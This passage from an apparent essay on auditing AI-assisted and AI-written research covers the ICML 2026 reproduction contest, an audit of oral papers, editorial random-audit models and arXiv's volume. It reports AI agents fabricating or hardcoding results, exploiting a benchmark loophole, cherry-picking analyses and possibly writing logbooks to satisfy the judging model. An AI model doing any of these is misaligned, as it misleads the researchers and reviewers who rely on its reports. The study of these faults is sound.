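The points system gave participants a further reason to choose easy claims. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a *toy* test at reduced scale earned one, and an inconclusive test earned nothing, even if the participant had honestly reported that the evidence was insufficient. Awarding the same points for reproduction and falsification is sensible, since it gives nobody a reason to favour the paper or attack it. But leaderboard rank depended more on the number of claims settled than on the care taken over any one of them.

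An unsigned reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second, reconstructs the leaderboard from the public records. The leader had 363 counted logbooks and ProCreations had 352, and both averaged about 19 papers a day. The judge gave the leader full points for more than 99% of 1,941 claims and found only three toy tests among them.

The two may account for a large share of the contest's successes. If nearly all of their logbooks had at least one verified claim, they covered between a third and two-thirds of the papers with a verified claim, depending on how much their choices of paper overlapped. Everyone else must have succeeded far less often. The two may have had better agents, chosen easier papers, or written their logbooks in a way that satisfied the judge, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

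Participants could also count some altered experiments as full reproductions. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, required them to run a larger experiment where feasible and to label toy tests clearly. But it let them replace a paid language model with a similar free one, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. This saves money, and a claim that holds for a second model is more convincing. If the claim fails with the substitute, the original result may still be correct for the original model.

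Some toy tests had little to do with the paper being checked. A participant in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, jighomena, tested whether a language model solved more maths problems when it had several tries, and presented this as a stand-in for a paper's claims about reasoning. In a logbook on a different paper, jighomena used the same test on ten problems. Neither test showed a gain, and neither could have shown whether the paper's method worked. The logbooks give estimated scores of four points and two points for these tests.

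### Conflicting verdicts

One language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Hugging Face's rules describe how it awarded points but do not include its error rate. The organisers planned to review the winners' logbooks themselves, but did not review all 6,816. They made the full record of an agent's session optional except for two special prizes, so the judge often had to rely on what the agent put in its logbook.

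Repeated attempts at the same paper give some idea of how reliable the verdicts are. According to the reconstruction in the reply to ProCreations, the judge marked 405 claims, in 240 papers, as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 concerned claims that another participant had verified.

One disputed claim covers values of a setting, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 on networks of 60 different widths and found that the claim failed there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. A test at 0.66 had missed the prediction, which this participant attributed to the calculation settling slowly. The judge accepted both verdicts because each logbook supported its own.

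The judge was therefore assessing the evidence in a logbook, not deciding whether the paper was right. A single counterexample can refute a general claim even if many other cases agree with it, so ProCreations' test deserves more weight if the calculation is correct. Counting verdicts would weight the two equally. Claims with only one logbook may be just as uncertain, but the totals would not show this.

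### The audit of oral papers

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, avoided self-selection by taking all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with each paper. They completed this for 105 papers, about as many as had public code.

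The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight of those. 程 gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five claims to check. 程 describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce, although the agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each.

The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, depending on how many claims a paper needed to be included. The score was low partly because of the limits of the check. When SAI left out experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or had lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Other failures came from problems with the papers or their files, such as missing code, broken software dependencies and results that did not match. Four papers relied on models that their providers had withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments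 exactly.

SAI also found contradictions that do not depend on a successful rerun. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper included a table of scores from a judging model, but the released code did not include that model.

机器之心 reports that SAI estimated the median cost of a full rerun at about $8,900, based on Google Cloud's list prices. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million, so rerunning them all would cost at least $4 million. Oral papers may need more computing than most, but participants in the open contest had $20 of credit each, so they probably couldn't repeat most large experiments at full scale.

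The results for ICML papers depend heavily on who checks them. In the ReproBridge audit, where people worked with agents and left out papers that were too hard to rerun, 70% of results held up. SAI's median was 28% to 30%, and the gap is too large to attribute to the papers without further evidence. In a fair comparison, both groups would check the same papers.

Reading a paper's code takes fewer resources than running every experiment, which makes random samples more practical. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from the main-track papers that had experiments. An agent compared each paper with its code, and a second pass tried to refute the agent's findings. After both steps, 609 discrepancies remained in the 87 papers with available code. The process found the code behind every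 result it traced for only eight of the 100 papers.

Eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged two to be incorrect and ten to be trivial. The rate of false alarms was low, probably partly because of the second pass and because each finding points to specific lines in the paper and code. This check did not measure how many faults the agent missed. Because the sample was random, we can estimate that the agent could find all the code for probably between 4% and 15% of experimental papers in the whole track.

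### Checking papers that AI wrote

Most of the papers in these tests had human authors. AI-authored papers are easier for agents to check in some respects, because the experiments usually run on a computer and systems such as FARS keep their code and logs. But rerunning their code can be less informative. For example, an agent that reran the Agents4Science script with the hardcoded success rate would get about the same figure and report a successful reproduction.

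To catch this, the agent has to read the code, as in the audit by Iversen and colleagues, or rebuild the experiment from the paper's description, as in the test by Kohler and colleagues. Rebuilding would expose many invented results because the new program would not contain the hardcoded values. But most mismatches in human-written papers came from incomplete descriptions. If the descriptions in AI-authored papers are just as incomplete, somebody would still have to check the original code to tell whether a mismatch came from an invented result.

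An agent may also miss the author's mistakes when both are built on the same model. Suppose 20% of papers contain a serious mistake. An independent checker that catches 60% of these would leave 8% of papers with an undetected mistake. If the checker makes the same mistake as the author half the time and catches 60% of the rest, 14% of papers would have an undetected mistake. Using a model from another company should help.

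The ICML logbooks are short research reports produced largely by coding agents, and they show some of the faults that auditors find in AI-authored papers, including tests that do not bear on the claim. They could also be useful evidence about such work, because their authors had to publish the code and results. By checking 100 randomly chosen logbooks, experts could estimate how often the judge's verdicts were justified, to within about ten percentage points.

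## A proposal for random audits by editors

Most of the audits described so far sampled papers. An editor considering a single paper can also sample the analyses it could have included. In economics and similar fields, authors usually support their main result with robustness checks, such as using different control variables or a shorter period. The authors choose which checks to show, and coding agents now let them run a great many with little effort. Sekeres (2026), in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, argues that this makes the author's own checks nearly worthless as evidence, and proposes that editors draw some checks at random.

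Fa and Culjak (2026) show in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* how easily an agent can find the result it is asked for. They gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no relation. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's confidence interval contains the first agent's estimate once both are in the same units. But a reader who saw only one analysis would not know that the other was possible.

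### Checks that the author chooses

In Sekeres's model, a hypothesis is true with probability *π* before anyone tests it, and the set of reasonable tests is fixed. Each test is favourable with probability *β* if the hypothesis is true (the test's power) and *α* if it is false. The author runs *n* tests and shows the editor whichever results she likes.

Suppose the editor asks for *k* favourable tests. The author can supply them if at least *k* of her *n* tests were favourable. The probability of this is

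- *A*₁ = P(Bin(*n*, *β*) ≥ *k*) if the hypothesis is true
- *A*₀ = P(Bin(*n*, *α*) ≥ *k*) if it is false

where Bin(*n*, *p*) is the number of successes in *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hypothesis is true, given that the author met the requirement, is

*πA*₁ / (*πA*₁ + (1 − *π*)*A*₀).

An editor might ask for three favourable tests of a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1, where each test has a false-positive probability of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. An author who runs 20 tests will almost certainly get at least three favourable results if the hypothesis is true, but she also has a 7.5% chance of getting them if it is false. Once she reports three, the probability that the hypothesis is true is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.075), or about 0.60. If she runs 100 tests, her chance of getting three favourable results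 for a false hypothesis rises to 88%, and the probability that the hypothesis is true drops to 0.11.

| Tests the author ran | Chance that a false hypothesis yields three favourable tests | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 46% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.11 |

The editor receives three favourable tests in every row and usually cannot tell which row applies. If she knew the author had run 100 tests, she could ask for 12 favourable ones, which would raise the probability to 0.96. The number she asks for has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of tests the author can run.

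*The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves a similar result for authors who try one analysis after another until one is significant. It also covers authors who sometimes stop and publish a null result. With the numbers above, an author who never stops early can try so many analyses that a significant result leaves the probability at the prior of 0.1. If she stops and publishes half the time she gets a null result, the probability after a significant result never falls below about 0.51. Journals that welcome null results would therefore preserve some of the value of significant ones.

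According to a summary by dyb, an earlier working paper by Nic Fishman and Sekeres, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, reports that an agent reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers took 40 hours. This makes testing about 172 times faster. The estimate comes from timing one agent once, but the average human reanalysis took 13 days, so the true ratio may well be higher.

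Fishman and Sekeres then calculated that if 50 favourable checks had been enough before to keep false findings at 5% of those a journal accepts, it would now need about 7,000. They calibrated the model on 103 economics papers and use the number to show that counting checks has stopped working, not to propose a rule. They also found that journals gain less from a stricter significance threshold than from requiring authors to disclose more tests. In the simple model above, running ten times as many tests roughly cancels a threshold ten times as strict.

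### Checks that the editor draws

Sekeres's alternative is for the editor to commit to a random audit and reveal the chosen tests only after the author has submitted the paper. The author or a referee then runs them. If *y* of the *r* audited tests are favourable, the odds that the hypothesis is true are

*π*/(1 − *π*) × (*β*/*α*)^*y* × ((1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*))^(*r* − *y*).

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. Each favourable test multiplies them by 16 and each unfavourable one divides them by 4.75. If all three tests are favourable, the odds rise to about 455 to 1, a probability of 0.998. If only two are, the probability is 0.86.

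The author's search doesn't weaken this evidence, because running every test in the set changes only which favourable tests she can show, not how many there are. A false hypothesis passes three randomly drawn tests with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, however many tests she ran.

How many tests an editor should audit depends on how reliable they are and how much error she will tolerate. If publishing a false claim does 19 times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, she should publish only claims that are at least 95% likely to be true. If she audits three tests, all three must be favourable, and about half of true hypotheses will fail. If she audits ten, five favourable tests are enough, and a true hypothesis will pass 99% of the time and a false one about once in 16,000.

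For larger audits, Sekeres gives an approximate formula. If the pass mark is a share *λ* of the tests, the number needed to keep a false hypothesis's chance of passing below *ε* is

*r* ≈ ln(1/*ε*) / [*λ* ln(*λ*/*α*) + (1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/(1 − *α*))].

With a pass mark of one half, the example requires about 8 tests for a chance of 1 in 1,000 and about 17 for a chance of 1 in a million. The formula does not include the number of tests the author ran.

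### Fixing the tests and the hypothesis

These results hold only if somebody fixes the set of reasonable tests before the author knows how they turn out. Otherwise, as Sekeres acknowledges, the author can fill the set with tests that will pass, and a random draw from it is no better than her own selection. The set also has to be broad enough to include the choices that could overturn the result, but not so broad that it includes tests of a different claim, whose failure would not count against hers.

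Somebody other than the author could define the set. In Fishman and Sekeres's system, one agent lists the analyses before running any, another reviews the list, and the system runs only what is on it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) goes further by letting one agent rate the possible choices and rule out even the one the original paper made, while another checks the code that runs the resulting analyses. These systems stop authors from choosing convenient tests, but they leave a language model to decide what is reasonable, and experts in the same field often disagree about that.

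Sekeres also concedes that the model assumes the tests are independent, when real tests are not. Robustness checks usually use the same data, so a chance pattern in the data can make many of them favourable at once. If all the tests always gave the same answer, three favourable results would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability in the example would be 0.64 instead of 0.998.

Fishman and Sekeres estimated that 100 tests in an economics paper carry about as much information as 85 independent ones, which would make the dependence between tests a minor problem. But they also found that differences between papers accounted for about 65% of the variation in test results. Some of that variation reflects real differences between hypotheses, and some may be luck that all the tests in a paper share. Only new data can separate the two, so a random audit of analyses can't replace replication.

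The choice of hypothesis is even harder to control. If a false hypothesis passes an audit with probability *p*, an author who tries *J* false hypotheses before presenting one has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*J* chance of finding at least one that would pass. Suppose there are only five reasonable tests, and the editor runs them all and requires three to be favourable. A false hypothesis then passes about once in 860 attempts, but an author who tries 1,000 has a 69% chance of finding at least one that passes, even though the editor has seen every test of that hypothesis.

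A thousand hypotheses is not many for an automated search. Novy-Marx and Velikov's software tested about 17,000 stock signals before any papers were written. Their paper reported the full number, so readers can take the size of the search into account. An AI system's logs could provide the same information, but only if the journal can be sure the author has handed over the logs of every run. Sekeres suggests that a public register of hypotheses and their tests would make the problem manageable in theory, though someone would still have to decide what goes into it.

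### Audits as a deterrent

Audits could also make authors more careful before they submit, if the expected penalty is large enough. Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model of competing laboratories gave a discouraging answer, since careless methods spread even when half of all studies were replications. The model's assumptions explain why carelessness pays so well. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish only positive results of new studies. Each laboratory has a power of 0.8 and a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, and its false-positive rate is

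0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*).

A laboratory's false-positive rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. Effort also takes time, so a laboratory at the minimum begins 60% more studies. It therefore publishes nearly nine times as many new findings as one at the starting effort, although 88% of its findings are false. At each step of the simulation, one laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one that inherits its methods.

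In another version of the model, Smaldino and McElreath started replication at 1% of studies and let laboratories evolve to do more. They reported that replication rose slowly to about 8%. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. In their version, replication rose to nearly 100% for a time, because hasty replications were easy to publish, and then fell again, while effort still collapsed.

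The difference came from a coding error in the original, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction that left their conclusions unchanged. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* describes a related model, including a version that favours the top laboratories less strongly. That version's results were only slightly less dramatic, so the decline does not seem to depend entirely on a few lucky winners.

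*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added random audits to the 2016 model and got a more hopeful result. Each audit covered the full record of a laboratory with at least 50 papers, so luck mattered less than in a replication of one study. The auditors knew exactly how many of the laboratory's findings were false, and they closed the laboratory if it was in the worst third. Audited laboratories then raised their effort by five points, and so did the laboratories that had founded them and the ones they had founded.

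Without audits, only 0.2% of simulations avoided a collapse in quality. This rose to 71% when audits covered 1.35% of papers, and to 95% when they covered 1.94%. Barnett and colleagues estimated that the higher level would cost $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, or $169 per published paper. Closing laboratories was unnecessary, since 90% of simulations at the lower level of auditing avoided the collapse when no laboratory closed.

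Almost all the benefit came from the assumption that audits make laboratories more careful. When Barnett and colleagues removed this increase in effort, only 0.4% of simulations avoided the collapse. The audits also failed in every simulation that began with an effort of 50, where the false-positive rate was about 7% instead of 5%. The model suggests that modest extra care could preserve good practice in a healthy field, but it does not show that audits would lead laboratories to take that care or restore good practice in a field already in decline.

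Barnett and colleagues cite a funder, Science Foundation Ireland, that introduced random audits of laboratory scientists to check experimental details and data. They also mention an audit of drug companies that led to better research practice. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study, makes the case for auditing universities' work on cells and animals. It argues that outsiders need a way to verify a laboratory's claims that it assigned animals to treatments at random or hid the treatments from the staff who measured the results.

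The audits Barnett and colleagues propose would likewise examine records without repeating experiments. They assume that an experienced researcher would spend a month on every ten papers. Because a simulation can't show how scientists would react, they recommend starting with a trial of five to ten laboratories.

### Penalties when AI wrote the paper

To deter anyone, the penalty has to fall on the people who submit the paper, because an AI author has no career to protect. These people may have read little of the code, but they chose the system and decided how carefully to check its work, so a penalty would still give them a reason to check more.

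Holding people responsible for their whole output would matter most for those who mass-produce papers. If editors audit 1% of papers and detect 80% of the faulty ones they audit, someone who submits one faulty paper has a 0.8% chance of being caught, but someone who submits 100 has a 55% chance of being caught at least once. A ban on further submissions would therefore be a serious threat to the second person, provided the journal can stop her from submitting under many names.

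Journals could also publish audit results for each AI system. Developers of unreliable systems could then lose customers, and a developer could correct a fault for every user at once. Without these results, researchers might copy whoever publishes most, as the laboratories do in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

Agents can also respond to checks that carry no penalty. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight agents that had to pass set checks with eight that did not. All eight checked agents recalculated their main numbers from saved data, but only one of the others did. But apart from a rerun that the rules required, the two groups did similar amounts of verification (11 instances against 8). The checks also did not cover the part of the work where the decisive error arose.

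In *OmniScientist* (2026), an agent cannot finish a stage until its work passes a set of fixed rules. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections were for selecting results badly, typically when an agent had run many analyses and presented a non-significant one as a finding. Only one rejection was for a number without a source. Such rules can catch familiar faults, but random audits can reach work that the agent had no specific instruction to check.

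### Hullman's objection

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using robustness and replicability to decide which papers deserve attention, and cites Fishman and Sekeres as one such proposal. She accepts automated checks of *integrity*, meaning whether a paper is what it claims to be, such as whether its references exist and its code produces its results. But she objects to treating other measurable features as signs of scientific value.

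She argues that reasonable analyses are not a random sample from a larger population, so the share that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Replication has a similar problem. A real effect may seldom replicate if the studies are too small, and a false one may replicate every time if each study repeats the same flaw. In the AI Scientist's workshop paper, the training and test data overlapped, and every rerun of the experiment would repeat that flaw.

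In Sekeres's model, if such a flaw in the data lets false hypotheses pass 60% of tests instead of 5%, three favourable random tests raise the probability that a hypothesis is true from 0.1 to only 0.21. The 0.998 in the earlier example therefore depends on knowing the false-positive rate, which an editor rarely knows.

Hullman also expects authors to put more effort into whatever reviewers measure and less into theory or better measurement. She suggests that early work on language models might have looked unpromising under a robustness filter because its gains were uneven. The materials experiment weakly supports her concern about effort. The unchecked agents more often tried to disprove their own claims, explain their results or do other exploratory work (17 instances against 10), but the difference could be due to chance.

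An audit doesn't have to treat the share of favourable tests as a probability, which partly answers Hullman. Sekeres states the prior, the error rates and the loss from a wrong decision, and derives the editor's choice from them. This is close to what Hullman asks of people who propose automated filters, and she mentions Fishman and Sekeres's model as a useful way to study how authors might adapt.

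Her own calculations also show that replication can be informative. Using a model fitted to the 100 replications in the psychology project, she calculated how often a reviewer could correctly judge whether a study's effect is large enough relative to its noise. Without further information, the best strategy is right 79.4% of the time. Knowing whether one exact replication succeeded raises this to 86.2%, and also knowing whether the original result was significant raises it to 92.5%.

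Neither piece of information helped the reviewer judge whether the reported direction of the effect was right, and the reviewer was correct 78.3% of the time in every case. Hullman treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the reviewer's best decision is to accept the reported direction whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That remained true even after a failed replication, so the decision never changed. An editor who wants to be 95% sure before publishing could well decide differently after a success than after a failure.

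The best reply is to start random audits with the integrity checks that Hullman accepts. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, she recommends that conferences themselves use validated AI tools to check whether the supplied code and data reproduce the key results, and whether the evidence supports the main claims. Many of the worst faults in AI-authored papers, such as hardcoded results, are the kind these checks look for.

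The set of things to check is also much easier to define. It can be the list of numbers in the paper, which the author can't change after submitting, and nobody has to decide which alternative analyses are reasonable. If a fifth of the numbers in a long paper have no support in its code or records, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If the checker recognises only 53% of such faults, which appears to be the highest share Claude Code found in the FabScore audit, the chance of catching at least one is still about 67%.

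## Can checking keep pace with AI output?

Checking ten numbers in one paper takes little work, but journals and preprint servers receive thousands of papers, and AI is adding more. Whether checking can keep up depends on how many papers need checking and how much work each check takes. The projects so far give some idea of both.

### The cases compared

| Case | Sampling frame | Choice of papers | Check | Number checked | Main result | Cost of checking, where known |
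|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 488 articles from three journals, 2008 | Teams chose from a limited list | Replication | 98 articles | 36% of positive results significant again | – |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | Prominent papers, 2010–2012 | Most citations and readers | Replication | 23 papers | 46% of effects replicated | $52,574 per paper that reached the laboratory |
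| SCORE, new data | 1,500 eligible papers | Random at first, then whatever teams could take on | Replication | 164 papers | 49% replicated | – |
| SCORE, same data | 600 papers | Random, then those with usable data | Reproduction | 145 papers | 72% at least approximately reproduced | – |
| Lu and colleagues' workshop test of the AI Scientist | 37 write-ups | The makers picked the best | Peer review | 3 papers | 1 above the acceptance threshold | – |
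| Agents4Science, as Bianchi and colleagues report it | 315 submissions | All complete submissions | Review by AI, then by people for the top 79 | 253 papers | 48 accepted | – |
| Chen and colleagues' FabScore audit | AI papers with code | All 27 accepted conference papers with code, and some from other sources | Comparison with code, partly rerun | 144 papers | 48% had a fabricated claim | – |
| Tang and colleagues' review of FARS | 166 papers | Reviewers' choice | Review with code and logs | 140 papers | 28% had a reported breach of integrity | – |
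| Lee and colleagues' Into the Unknown | 135 papers by nine agents | All | Comparison with code and logs, by AI | 135 papers | 84% failed on integrity | 28 minutes of machine time per paper |
| Kosmos | Three reports | Developers' choice of reports | Judgement by experts | 102 statements | 79% accurate | – |
| ICML 2026 open reproduction | About 6,600 papers | Volunteers' choice | Reproduction by agents | 2,226 papers | 51% had a verified claim | About $7 of credit per paper, plus volunteers' own costs |
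| Biomedical references, from Retraction Watch | Nearly 2.5 million papers | All | Search for cited works | Nearly 2.5 million papers | 1 in 277 early-2026 papers cited a non-existent work | – |

These percentages don't show whether human or AI science is more reliable, because the checks test different things. Only the projects on human-written papers collected new data. Auditors of AI papers have mostly compared each paper with its code, logs or data, so a paper could pass even if its findings were false. There is therefore no replication rate for AI-authored science to compare with SCORE's 49%.

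Most of the samples either weren't random to begin with or didn't stay random. The projects on human-written papers lost studies that were expensive to replicate or whose authors did not supply data. In the AI audits, papers were left out because files were missing or because the system's makers showed only their best work. The audits that covered every paper either used a check a machine could do or had a small archive.

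### Output and the arXiv cap

Researchers post papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, without waiting for peer review, so its submissions are an early measure of output. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the growth, though the totals don't show how many papers AI mostly wrote. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

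On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed growth.

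The cap limits each person's submissions but not the total, so 21,000 people submitting two papers each could match the October figure. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to whoever submits a paper, so co-authors in large collaborations can take turns. One submitter would need almost seven years to post the 166 FARS papers, but 83 submitters could do it in a month.

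The cap may still discourage careless submissions, because rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, even though researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days.

### How many checks are enough

Checking 1% of September's submissions would take 404 checks, and 1% of October's would take 422.

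A random sample of 404 papers is large enough to estimate arXiv's overall failure rate. If half of them fail, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and it would be about the same if arXiv received ten times as many papers. Comparing AI systems requires a separate sample from each. At 100 papers per system, 20 systems would require 2,000 checks, or 8,000 a year if developers changed every system once a quarter. That is more than the roughly 4,800 a year needed for 1% coverage, but the total grows with the number of systems and updates, regardless of how many papers each system writes.

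To keep catching the same share of false papers, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the number of papers. Suppose 10% of September's papers contain a serious false result, and a check detects 80% of the false papers it covers. The 404 checks would catch about 32 false papers and miss about 4,000. At the same rates, 404 checks in September 2016 would also have caught about 32, but out of 987 false papers.

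Deterrence also requires checking a constant share of papers. Suppose someone submits two faulty papers every month for a year. If auditors check 1% of all papers and detect 80% of the faulty ones they check, they have about an 18% chance of catching at least one of the 24. If total output doubles and the number of checks stays the same, that chance falls to 9%. If they checked 10% of papers, it would be 86%. A server that could not check 10% of everything could still check 10% of papers from its most frequent submitters.

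Whether 404 checks a month is feasible depends on the kind of check. SCORE had 865 researchers, though many worked on other parts of the programme, and it took years to finish replicating 164 papers. At September's rate, 164 replications would cover 1% of new arXiv papers for 12 days. At SCORE's median of 545 participants per replication, 404 replications a month would need about 220,000 people. Most arXiv papers don't study people, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

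Agents are much cheaper, although their costs also vary widely. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. It capped each attempt at 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which it priced at $2 an hour, so the computing cost at most $192 per attempt. The next table compares this with costs from earlier projects.

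| Check | Cost per paper | Cost of 404 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning working code on a secure cloud machine | $1.35–$1.80 | $550–$730 |
| Computing credit in the ICML 2026 contest | $7 | $2,800 |
| Maximum processor time in RECLAIM | $192 | $78,000 |
| Reproduction for leading economics journals | $365 | $147,000 |
| Full rerun of a median ICML 2026 oral paper | $8,900 | $3.6 million |
| Replication in cancer biology | $52,574 | $21 million |

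The first three rows leave out the time of the people who prepare the code or judge the results.

### Checks that need only a computer

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues sorted papers by what their authors had released and gave each paper to four agents. When the authors had released code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers. The best rate fell to 27% without trained models and 15% without code. More computing power would not have solved the main problem, because failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their allotted processor time. On the papers with the largest allowance, the agents used 6% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

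Most of the failures in RECLAIM were caused by the agents' own mistakes, so a failed check there is weak evidence against a paper. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models available, and better models would probably succeed more often. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have almost reached the maximum score on an older benchmark, in which agents rerun code known to work.

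Comparing a paper with its own records takes less time than writing it. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents spent 1,943 hours writing 135 papers, or about 14 hours each, and the judge spent 63 hours grading them, or about 28 minutes each.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes how AI agents audited 50 papers from two journals in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice. Each audit took about 40 minutes. At that rate, running about 40 audits at once, around the clock, could cover every paper arXiv received in September.

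People would then have to judge which of the reported faults were real. Udell's agents reported 1,105 possible faults, or 22 per paper, and experts had not yet judged how many were real. At that rate, September's submissions would yield about 890,000 possible faults. At ten minutes each, a person would need about four hours per paper, and the whole month's submissions would need about 930 people working full time. A 1% sample would need only nine or ten people. Sampling therefore remains useful even when machines can examine every paper, because it limits the work left for experts.

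Some faults also survive a rerun. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 AI papers. One paper's code crashed when the audit ran it with the benchmark's official scoring program, which a reviewer who read only the text would have missed. But another paper's code earned a genuine score by exploiting a loophole in the benchmark. Rerunning it confirmed the score, so somebody had to read the code to see that the score did not mean what the benchmark's designers intended.

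A computer also can't tell whether the data was really collected. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) built a system that reconstructs a published analysis from the paper and its dataset. They point out that forensic tests can flag suspicious patterns but can't verify that the data was collected as described. This matters less for AI papers that use public datasets or simulations, since an auditor can get the same data independently.

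### Claims that need new data

Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, divides the assessment of a claim into three questions: whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether a test on new data would give a similar result. Briggs expects AI to take over most of the work on the first two, because they mainly involve existing information. The third requires collecting new data, so Briggs expects the number of cited but unreplicated claims to keep growing.

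Replications also compete with new studies for laboratories, equipment and participants. Kubota and colleagues note that replications take time, and that they are hard to publish and can be risky for a career because other scientists don't regard them as original research. If AI supplies more hypotheses worth testing, new studies may leave even less capacity for replications.

Money can't remove all the delays. The average study in the cancer biology project took 197 weeks. This was partly because of missing materials and paperwork, but tumours also need time to grow. Testing a claim about a school programme's effect after five years means following new pupils for five years.

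Robots could speed up some laboratory work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions a mobile robot that searched for better photocatalysts on its own and a laboratory called A-Lab that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether A-Lab had identified its compounds correctly. If a robot's measurements are unreliable, its replications would need checking too.

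Replication is cheaper when new data are being collected anyway. Briggs suggests retesting claims based on regular surveys whenever a new wave comes out. Researchers could use one wave to test hundreds of claims at little extra cost, which would considerably increase the share of claims checked in fields that rely on such surveys. But one unusual wave could distort many of the results.

### Proofs that a computer can check

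Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check every proof if the author writes the theorem and proof in the language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean. The program verifies that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Ding and colleagues describe proof assistants as sound verifiers, meaning that they accept only valid proofs, so nobody needs a sample to estimate how many accepted proofs are wrong.

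Repeated attempts also don't make an accepted proof less trustworthy. An author who tries 1,000 analyses of a false hypothesis will probably find some that seem to support it, but a proof assistant will reject every attempted proof of a false theorem, even if an AI system tries 1,000. Readers therefore don't need to know how many attempts failed before one was accepted.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's verbal claim. For example, a definition might leave out an awkward case, making the theorem easier to prove but less useful. Reading the theorem and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, though. If AI systems produced more theorems than people could read, reviewers could check a sample.

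Udell's audits contain examples of what a proof assistant would and would not catch. The agents reported that one published theorem, applied to an example with three variables, implied that 0 ≥ 2. If they are right, no proof assistant would have accepted the proof. They also found that another paper claimed a speedup of 2.5 times, although the released timings showed 1.32 times. A proof assistant could not have caught this because the claim was about a measurement.

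### From checked AI papers to unchecked ones

Suppose an auditor checks 100 papers by an AI system and finds a serious fault in ten. A reader can expect a similar rate in the system's other papers if the process that produces them is stable, the auditor chose at random from a complete list of the system's papers, and the check is independent of the author.

AI systems can change much faster than human research habits do. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared 39 papers from each of three coding agents. Experiments were too small to support the conclusions in 82% of Kimi Code's papers, 41% of Codex's and 26% of Claude Code's. But Codex fabricated results less often than Claude Code, so the agents' ranking depended on which fault was counted. All three agents ran undersized experiments more often when the work needed graphics processors. A measured failure rate may therefore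 stop applying when the developer changes the model or users move to a different kind of problem.

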